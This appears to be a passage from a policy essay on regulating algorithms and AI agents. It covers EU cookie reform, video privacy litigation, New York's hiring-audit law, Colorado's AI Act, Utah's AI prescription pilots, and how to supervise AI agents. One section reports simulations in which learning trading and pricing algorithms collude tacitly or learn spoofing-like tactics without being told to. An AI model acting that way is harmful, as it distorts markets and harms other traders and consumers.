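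### The EU's proposed reform

The European Commission's bill to amend the right against automated decisions would also change the cookie rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that a new Article 88a of the GDPR would replace the ePrivacy rule wherever a company processes personal data. It would exempt more purposes from consent, such as security and some kinds of audience measurement. Article 88b would let people refuse consent once, through an automatic browser signal that sites would have to respect.

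The member states' governments agreed in October 2026 that a site should have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again, Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. The Commission had proposed six months. The governments would also drop the consent requirement for cookies that measure advertising based on a page's content or limit how often a person sees the same advertisement. But they left out the duty to provide a browser signal, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). KIberblick expects the European Parliament's position in February 2027. Until the governments and Parliament agree, Article 5(3) stays as it is.

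Max Schrems, the founder of noyb, accused Google and some governments of trying to keep the banners. Whatever their motives, the governments removed the browser signal, the part of the proposal that best fits the experimental evidence. With a signal, the companies that profit from consent would no longer be the ones asking for it, while a waiting period only makes them ask less often. But the signal also has a weakness, because browser makers would design it and the maker of the most popular browser also sells advertising.

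### A videotape law applied to streaming

The US Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 forbids a "video tape service provider" to disclose what identified customers have watched unless they consent. Congress passed it after a Washington newspaper obtained a list of 146 films rented by Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, and wrote about them in 1987. Customers can sue violators for at least $2,500 each.

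The Video Privacy Protection Act still applies after the decline of videotape because it also covers "similar audio visual materials" and applies to delivery as well as rental and sale. In 2012 the streaming service Hulu argued that "materials" had to be physical objects. A federal court disagreed because it read the Act as covering video content regardless of how it reached the viewer (Mondaq, 2012). The Act names only one technology, but the word "similar" lets it apply almost entirely by function.

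The word "consumer" was harder to apply. The Act defines it as a "renter, purchaser, or subscriber of goods or services" from such a provider. At a video shop, it was rarely in doubt who met this definition, but on a modern website people watch clips free of charge and may sign up only for a newsletter. Many sites also contain the Meta Pixel, code that can send Facebook data showing who watched which video.

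Michael Salazar subscribed to newsletters from the National Basketball Association and from a sports site owned by Paramount, and sued both over the Pixel. In the basketball case, the Second Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, accepted that a newsletter subscriber could be a consumer. The Seventh Circuit agreed in *David Vance Gardner v. MeTV* (2025), reasoning that even someone who bought a Flintstones sweatshirt from a video site would qualify. The Sixth Circuit disagreed in *Salazar v. Paramount Global* (2025), reading "goods or services" in context to mean only audiovisual ones. The D.C. Circuit (2025) later rejected a similar claim by a subscriber to a newspaper's newsletter. Whether the same disclosure is illegal can therefore depend on which circuit's law applies.

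Other words in the Act also proved hard to apply. The First and Eleventh Circuits disagreed about whether the Act protects people who only download a free video app. The Ninth Circuit held that it doesn't cover ordinary cinemas. In 2025 the Second Circuit, which had read "consumer" broadly, held in *Solomon v. Flipps Media* that the Act protects only information an ordinary person could use to identify the viewer, not code that only a company like Facebook can decode.

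The Supreme Court heard Salazar's case against Paramount on 14 October 2026 and has not yet ruled. According to the transcript (U.S. Supreme Court, *Salazar v. Paramount Global*, 2026), Salazar's lawyer argued that Congress had put audiovisual limits in two of the Act's definitions but not in its definition of "consumer". Chief Justice Roberts recalled a favourite example of former Justice Breyer's, which asks whether a park's ban on pets applies to a snail in someone's pocket. Kunzelman (2026), in *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look*, reports that Justice Kagan found the wording "relatively clear" and told Paramount it could simply ask for consent. Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* describes several justices as hesitant about a broad reading, while Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy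 Victory*, expected the privacy side to win.

Whoever wins, the Act will cover a video clip but not the article beside it, although a person's reading can be just as private. A win for Salazar would probably also lead companies to ask for consent more often. Since 2013, they have been able to get it online for up to two years at a time. Those requests would at least be more meaningful than a cookie banner, because the Act requires consent to be separate from other terms, and a site with 100,000 affected subscribers could owe $250 million if it failed to ask.

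### New York City's audits of hiring software

An audit requirement makes a specialist responsible for checking a system, whereas a consent requirement leaves that work to the person at risk. The New York City Council passed *Local Law 144 of 2021*, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, by the research institute Data & Society, describes the law as one of the first in the world to require an independent bias audit of any algorithmic system.

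The law covers an "automated employment decision tool", which uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or recommendation. It applies when an employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's rules interpret this phrase narrowly, to cover only employers that rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

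An employer that uses a covered tool needs an independent audit no more than a year old. It must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026) gives the penalties as $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

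The auditor has to compare selection rates across sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two. If software picks 290 of 1,000 applicants for interviews, its overall selection rate is 29 percent. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
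| **Men** | 500 | 135 | 27% | 0.87 |
| **Women** | 500 | 155 | 31% | 1.00 |
| **White** | 800 | 240 | 30% | 1.00 |
| **Black** | 200 | 50 | 25% | 0.83 |
| **White men** | 400 | 100 | 25% | 0.71 |
| **White women** | 400 | 140 | 35% | 1.00 |
| **Black men** | 100 | 35 | 35% | 1.00 |
| **Black women** | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.43 |

American regulators have long used four-fifths, or 0.80, as a rough warning level. The software passes when the auditor looks at sex and race separately, but Black women do less than half as well as the most selected groups, so the city was right to require figures that combine sex and race.

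Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.43 and keep using the software, although a lawyer for rejected applicants might use the figure against the employer. The ratio doesn't measure whether the software picks good employees, and the audit need not cover age or disability.

### Missing audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for published audits, as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool.

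The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. If a tenth of the 391 employers had a covered tool, 18 audits would mean that nearly half of covered employers complied, but if 60% had one, the figure would be about 8%. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell a law-breaking employer from an exempt one, which is the problem the paper's title refers to.

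The definition makes it easy for an employer to be exempt. Suppose an employer gives the software's score 40% of the weight in its decision, and the interview and references 30% each. The law applies because the score counts most. If the employer lowers the score's weight to 35% and raises the interview's to 35%, the law no longer applies unless the score can overrule the other factors. The change would make little difference to who gets the job. Only the employer knows the weights, and it doesn't have to report them or explain why it considers itself exempt.

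The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 and published the results in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors judged enforcement "ineffective".

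The city department that enforces Local Law 144 had relied mainly on complaints and received only two in the first two years. Three-quarters of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software never reached the right office. Better call handling would solve only part of the problem, because applicants can't complain about software they don't know about, and an employer that ignores the law doesn't send the notice that is supposed to tell them. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations.

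An inexpensive remedy would be to require every large employer that uses scoring software to file a short statement, even if it considers itself exempt. Inspectors could then check the reasons for any claimed exemption, and a missing statement would itself be evidence of a breach. Neither *Null Compliance* nor the state audit measured whether the law had made hiring fairer, and the small number of published audits would make that difficult to find out.

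### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado went further in May 2024, when Governor Jared Polis signed the first comprehensive state law on AI. The law covered "high-risk" systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people, in fields such as employment, lending and housing. Developers and the companies using their systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The companies using the systems would also have needed risk-management programmes and yearly impact assessments.

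The law never took effect. It was due to start in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June in a bill covered by Government Technology's *Colorado Passes Bill Amending Current AI Legislation*. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued. On 24 April 2026 the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, the first time the federal government had tried to overturn a state AI law, according to LawFuel. The department argued that provisions meant to promote diversity treated people differently because of characteristics such as race. Three days later, a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the request of both sides.

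The legislature replaced the law within weeks, by votes of 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's challenge could still delay it.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | AI that is a "substantial factor" in an important decision | Automated technology that "materially influences" one |
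| **Duty to prevent discrimination** | Reasonable care | None beyond existing law |
| **Impact assessments** | Yearly | None |
| **Main remaining duties** | – | Notices, documentation and rights for the people affected |

Colorado's replacement for its AI Act removes the duty of care (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* compares the two laws in more detail.

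The 2024 law failed the durability test completely, but that is not evidence of whether impact assessments reduce discrimination, since no company ever had to complete one under it. The new law keeps the duty to tell people, which is the easiest part to carry out. It also keeps New York's weakness, because a company will usually be the first to judge whether its software "materially influences" a decision.

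### Whether ordinary discrimination law is enough

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objects to such laws altogether. Its *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025) argues that the law should punish bad outcomes whatever the means, and that banning discrimination itself works better than Colorado's approach. It also jokes that it would be hard to keep a light switch out of the state's definition of AI. The joke is unfair to the 2024 law, whose main duties applied only to important decisions about people, but the wider argument is serious. Federal law already forbids employers to use any selection method, whether a neural network or a manager's hunch, that disproportionately excludes a protected group without a good business reason.

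Lawsuits show that general law can apply to hiring software. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023 after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through its systems. In 2025, a federal judge in California let his age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40.

But most applicants see only their own result. In the example above, 85 of the 100 Black women are rejected, and 65 of every 100 white women. None of them could discover the ratio of 0.43 without figures that only the employer or its supplier holds, and the employer may prefer not to calculate it, because a bad result could help someone sue. A ban on discrimination does little about cases that nobody notices. It also depends on officials who want to enforce it, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on disproportionate effects.

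This is a strong argument for a duty to look for bias, but it doesn't show that the duty should apply only to AI. In 1978 federal agencies issued guidelines telling employers to keep records of how their selection procedures affected each race and sex, whether they used a written test, an interview or anything else. A city could likewise require large employers to publish impact ratios for their hiring as a whole. Employers could then no longer avoid the duty by adjusting the weight of a score, and the ratios would reflect bias from recruiters as well as software. But a single ratio wouldn't show which step caused a gap, so an employer with a bad result would still need to audit its software separately.

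## What greater autonomy does to each kind of rule

Many technology-neutral rules assume that a person makes the decisions. Some apply only if somebody intended a result, unlike American discrimination law, which an employer can break without meaning to. Others reserve a task for people with a licence, or require a firm to supervise its staff. These assumptions caused little trouble while people made the decisions. When an AI agent makes them, a rule's wording may still cover the activity even though nobody meets the rule's conditions.

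### Intent and market manipulation

American law has banned spoofing in futures markets since 2010. It defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The ban covers orders from both people and software, but prosecutors have to prove that a person intended to cancel the order.

In the first criminal trial under the US ban on spoofing, in 2015, prosecutors could prove intent because a person had designed the software. The trader Michael Coscia used programs that placed small orders on one side of the market and large ones on the other, then cancelled the large ones within a fraction of a second. The programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act as decoys. A jury convicted Coscia, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017.

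Prosecutors failed to convict a software developer in one case where someone else used the program. Jitesh Thakkar's company had built the trading program for Navinder Sarao, a British trader who pleaded guilty to spoofing. In 2019 a judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped them.

A learning algorithm could make proof even harder. Suppose a developer rewards an algorithm only for profit. While trying different orders, it places some large ones and cancels them. The price moves in its favour, so it does this again. The code contains no instruction to deceive anyone, and no programmer can testify to having written one.

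American law against price-fixing requires an agreement between competitors, but pricing algorithms in simulations have raised prices without one. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) simulated two identical companies, each with an algorithm that set its price every period using only the market prices and its own profit. The algorithms could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods. In 36% of the simulations, they also learned to punish price cuts so effectively that undercutting for one period was unprofitable.

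Suppose, for illustration, that each company earns 10 per period at high prices and 6 at competitive ones. A company that undercuts its rival earns 14 in that period, but the rival punishes it by cutting its own price for the next four, so the first company earns 6 in each. It earns 38 over the five periods, when it could have earned 50 by keeping its price high.

50,000 periods would take 137 years for a shop that changes prices daily, but less than 14 hours for an algorithm that acts every second. But most simulations did not produce fully effective punishments, so this kind of collusion is far from automatic.

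Dou and colleagues found a similar effect in simulated financial markets, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). Their speculators were algorithms that had private information about an asset's value and learned to trade through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. Trading heavily on such information moves the price and leaves less profit for everyone. The algorithms learned to trade less on this information, which raised their profits above the competitive level but made prices less informative and assets harder to trade.

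The algorithms colluded in two ways. Some held back because others would punish heavy trading, but only when prices were not too efficient and the speculators' information advantage was not too large. Others shared the same flaw in how they learned, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity". For example, they might all give up on heavy trading after a few unlucky losses and never discover that it would have been profitable. This second kind of collusion persisted even in efficient markets. A rule based on intent is especially hard to apply to it, because even the algorithms' behaviour does not amount to a plan. According to *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), Cont and Xiong found that learning market makers also settled on spreads above the competitive level.

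These simulations use simplified markets, so they don't show how common such collusion is. They do show that the harm can occur without the intent or agreement the law requires. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) makes this point about price-fixing and cites a proposal that authorities focus on tools that make collusion easier, including pricing algorithms, even when there is no conspiracy.

Legislators can also drop the intent requirement without mentioning AI. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 covers orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price. A trader can defend an order by showing a legitimate reason for it. One of the CFTC's anti-manipulation rules covers reckless as well as intentional conduct, so it might apply to a firm that released a learning algorithm without checking whether it deceived other traders.

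Under an effects test, honest market makers may have to explain themselves, because they also cancel most of their orders. It seems reasonable to make firms stop and correct harmful trading whatever they intended, while reserving prison sentences for people who meant to deceive.

### Licences and Utah's AI prescriptions

State and federal laws in the United States let only licensed professionals prescribe drugs (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). These laws don't restrict the tools a doctor uses to reach a decision, but they assume that a person makes it.

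Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions by making an exception to its licensing law rather than rewriting it. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for one company for a limited time if the agency that enforces those rules agrees. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose system began handling renewals in January 2026. The system can renew about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

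The system first checks the patient's identity and existing prescription. It then asks about the patient's health, checks for drug interactions, and either recommends a renewal or refers the case to a doctor. In the first phase, a doctor reviews every recommendation before it reaches a pharmacist. In the second, the system can send renewals directly to the pharmacist, and doctors check its work afterwards.

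Doctors were originally to review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state later tightened this, and each group of drugs now needs 250 filled prescriptions before it can advance, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. But even if doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2% at a 95% confidence level, which would mean about 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 automatic renewals.

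Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review them agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. No second doctor checked the cases that the first had approved, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

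The system referred the other 28% of cases to doctors, who considered 31% of these referrals too cautious. Doctronic's co-founder said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help patients, but the 91% figure applies to the more cautious version. Doctors would need to repeat the test on the new version, as they would under a medical device's change control plan.

About three months after the pilot launched, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The pilot was still in its first phase in August. Its 12-month term ended in October 2026, and it is unclear whether the state has extended it.

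Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started, and asked the state to suspend it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good reason in the first phase, but it won't apply in the second, when a doctor will no longer review every renewal.

A medical licence shows that a doctor is competent, and it gives the state somebody to discipline and patients somebody to sue. Utah's pilot separates these functions. The system has to meet benchmarks instead of passing exams. Each renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor, patients keep their right to sue, and the company must have malpractice insurance or insure itself.

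Professional discipline is the weak point. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, the state's licensing division will not enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a doctor who only lends a name to a renewal, relies on the AI and has no direct contact with the patient. That clause is hard to reconcile with the office's public statement that the licensing standards for responsible professionals are "untouched". A patient could still sue the doctor, but a court would have to decide what care to expect from a doctor who never saw the case.

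Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that no software holds a medical licence or takes on professional duties, and that AI companies are trying to avoid the accountability that doctors face. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told AP that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something non-human. He does not oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

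In October 2026 Utah went further and let a company called Nolla Health use AI to write first prescriptions for mild acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). At first, two doctors must approve every prescription. The company can apply to have doctors review prescriptions after they are issued only once the doctors agree with the system at least 95% of the time and the system has missed none of its automatic stops. Later, doctors would check a monthly sample of at least 10% of prescriptions.

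The clause on patients' remedies also changed. Doctronic's agreement preserves remedies for anyone "harmed" by its AI, whereas the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla refers to people "physically harmed". The narrower wording might lead to disputes over losses other than physical harm.

Utah cannot waive federal law, so the pilots depend partly on federal regulators choosing not to intervene. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A bill in Congress, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), would give AI prescribing a firmer basis by letting AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the technology. The bill would not settle who is responsible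 for mistakes. It was still with a House committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview*, and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Another bill that would restrict AI, Skeete's *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026*, applies to insurance. It would require a licensed professional to decide personally whether to refuse a claim that involves medical judgement.

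### Supervising an agent between reviews

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires American stockbrokers to have a "reasonably designed" system for supervising each "associated person". Federal securities law also lets the SEC punish a broker that fails to supervise "another person who commits such a violation". An AI agent is not a person, so these provisions fit it badly. The broker is still responsible for its own violations, and an investigator could ask whether the firm properly supervised the employee who chose and installed the agent. But this is an indirect way to deal with a mistake the employee never saw.

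Supervision also depends on people working slowly enough for a manager to follow. If an agent gets 99.9% of its steps right and its errors are independent, its chance of making at least one error is about 2% in a 20-step task and about 18% in a 200-step task. A manager who sees only the final result may not notice a wrong step in the middle.

Checking a sample has limits too. If 1% of an agent's tasks contain a particular fault, a manager who checks 50 at random has only a 39% chance of seeing it. Checking 300 raises the chance to 95%. But if the agent completes 3,000 tasks between weekly reviews, about 30 of them will already contain the fault by the time the manager checks.

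Copies of one agent may all have the same fault. In a bank with 100 employees, people usually make different mistakes, and some may notice what others missed. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* similarly argues that a market can cope with naive traders if their errors are independent, but may not cope with agents that share a model or training data.

Agents tested before release still need supervision. Stanley argues that full validation is nearly impossible when a tool's behaviour changes after release and employees keep finding new uses for it. That is too pessimistic about agents with a frozen model and a narrow task, but it describes many general-purpose tools well.

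For an agent that acts quickly, reasonable supervision probably must include limits that are checked before each action, such as a cap on payments, as well as a log and a way to stop the agent. Monitoring was not enough at Knight Capital, where no limit blocked the orders. A financial regulator could treat such limits as part of the existing duty to supervise. Saying so in advance would help, because a firm might otherwise think that reviewing a weekly sample of actions was enough.

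### How quickly labels and thresholds age

Technology-specific rules have a different problem. The systems they describe may no longer exist by the time the rules apply. METR, a research group that evaluates AI, measures progress by the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software-related tasks.

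The CFTC took about 54 months to go from proposing Regulation AT to withdrawing it. At METR's rate, the length of tasks that models can do would double 15 times in that period, growing about 33,000-fold. If models could do one-hour tasks at the start, they could do tasks lasting 16 working years by the end. This calculation illustrates how slow rulemaking can be compared with the technology, and is not a forecast.

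The table makes the same comparison for other processes, and adds METR's older estimate of a doubling every seven months.

| Process | Approximate length | Growth if task length doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OCC framework, after the April 2026 guidance** | 7 months | 4-fold | 2-fold |
| **Initial term of a Utah pilot** | 12 months | 10-fold | 3-fold |
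| **AI Act, from entry into force to first amendment** | 24 months | 100-fold | 11-fold |
| **Regulation AT, from proposal to withdrawal** | 54 months | 33,000-fold | 210-fold |

The trend may not hold. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's earlier data, predicts that growth of about tenfold a year will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets, though METR's November figure is still about tenfold. Progress may also be slower in other kinds of work. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the measures that sped up were mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. A model that succeeds half the time is far too unreliable to send payments by itself.

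The tests also become outdated. METR had to build harder tasks because most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A law that imposed extra duties on models above a certain score would have needed a similar update.

Labels go out of date less obviously. As suppliers add agents to ordinary banking software, the exclusion for agentic AI in the April 2026 model guidance may cover more of a bank's systems without any change to its wording. A duty that applied only to agentic AI would have the opposite problem and spread to harmless products.

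Greater autonomy barely affects some specific rules. A $500 limit on each payment works the same way whether an agent can complete a one-hour task or a one-year task, although inflation will eventually make the limit too low. A requirement for an employee to approve every step becomes outdated quickly, because approval is practical for ten steps a day but becomes meaningless at 10,000.

### Four designs for AI agents

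Regulators could rely on technology-neutral duties alone. Dickinson and the American Enterprise Institute prefer general law, and Britain's FCA has chosen to apply its existing rules to AI. Relying on neutral duties makes it hard for a firm to escape responsibility by changing its technology. But it leaves the gaps around intent, licences and supervision open until legislators or courts fill them, and firms may learn what the rules require only after an accident.

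Legislatures could instead pass AI-specific statutes, which the attorneys general in Pape's report tend to favor. A statute can impose duties directly on the developer, which a bank's customers and examiners may be unable to reach. But it also needs a definition that stays usable and a political majority that continues to support it. Colorado's legislature replaced its AI law before the law took effect.

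A mixed design keeps the neutral duties and adds controls when a system has a particular power, such as moving money or changing treatment. Wang and Barocas's preference for regulating uses and effects lends some support to this design, as do Herbosch's targeted duties and the OCC's attention to how much a bank lets a system do. Utah's pilots partly follow it already. A system that can start a treatment needs approval from two doctors at first, while one that only renews prescriptions needs approval from one.

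The mixed design can cover too much, since a simple standing order also moves money without anyone approving each payment. The controls must therefore be cheap to apply to simple systems. Firms may also change their procedures to avoid triggering the controls, as employers can under New York's hiring law.

Finally, regulators could keep the details in guidance and revise it often, as the OCC plans to do. Stanley thinks AI is changing too quickly for any fixed framework. But an agency can also withdraw guidance quickly, as the CFPB did in 2025. Utah's temporary agreements are a stricter version of this approach. They bind the company, they expire, and the state designed them to produce evidence on whether a rule needs changing.

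### A refund agent under each design

In a hypothetical case, an American bank's AI agent can approve or refuse refunds of up to $500. The supplier updates the underlying model, and the agent starts to misread one type of complaint. Before anyone notices, it refuses 300 valid claims, averaging $120, from customers whose debit cards thieves had used. It also approves 200 invalid claims averaging $80. The customers lose $36,000 and the bank loses $16,000.

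Under technology-neutral duties alone, the bank is responsible for all of these mistakes. The federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act requires banks to investigate reports of unauthorised payments and correct errors, whether a person or a machine handles the report. The bank also bears the cost of refunds it shouldn't have paid, unless it can recover the money or its contract lets it claim against the supplier. Examiners could criticise its controls. The weakness of relying on these duties is that some customers who are wrongly refused will believe the refusal and never complain.

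An AI-specific statute might add nothing. The EU's AI Act, for example, lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but not refunds. A statute written for agents could require the supplier to warn customers such as the bank before an update and give them test results. The supplier would then answer for breaching those duties, while the bank would still owe its own customers their money. But the statute might not apply if the bank had used a simple rule-based program that made the same mistakes.

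A rule with a functional trigger for moving money would have required the bank to have certain controls in place before it switched the agent on. These might include a daily limit, a log, a test after every update and a named manager with the power to stop the agent. The bank would be held responsible for missing controls even if nobody lost money, and the manager might be too. A daily limit of $2,000 would have capped the invalid refunds at about 25 a day.

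That limit would not have protected the 300 customers with valid claims, because refusing a refund does not involve a payment. Protecting them required a second trigger based on the authority to reject claims. The test after each update might have protected both groups, but only if it included both valid and invalid claims.

With frequently revised guidance, the bank still answers to its customers under the same neutral law, and it also has to explain to an examiner why it didn't test the update. Regulators could revise the guidance to cover model updates within months of noticing the problem. But customers usually can't sue a bank for ignoring guidance, and the guidance's effect depends on how often examiners visit.

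| Design | Who repays customers | Who else might answer | Required before the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral duties alone** | Bank | Supplier, if the contract allows | Reasonable controls that the bank chooses |
| **AI-specific statute** | Bank | Supplier, if the statute covers it | Whatever the statute lists, if refunds are covered |
| **Neutral duties plus functional triggers** | Bank | Named manager | Limits, log, tests and a way to stop the agent |
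| **Frequently revised guidance** | Bank | Supplier, if the contract allows | Nothing binding beyond the neutral duties |

The bank owes its customers the same $36,000 under all four designs, so the choice of design mostly affects prevention and whether anyone else shares the blame. Functional triggers work best for prevention here, provided the bank can't avoid them by having an employee click "approve" on thousands of refunds a day.
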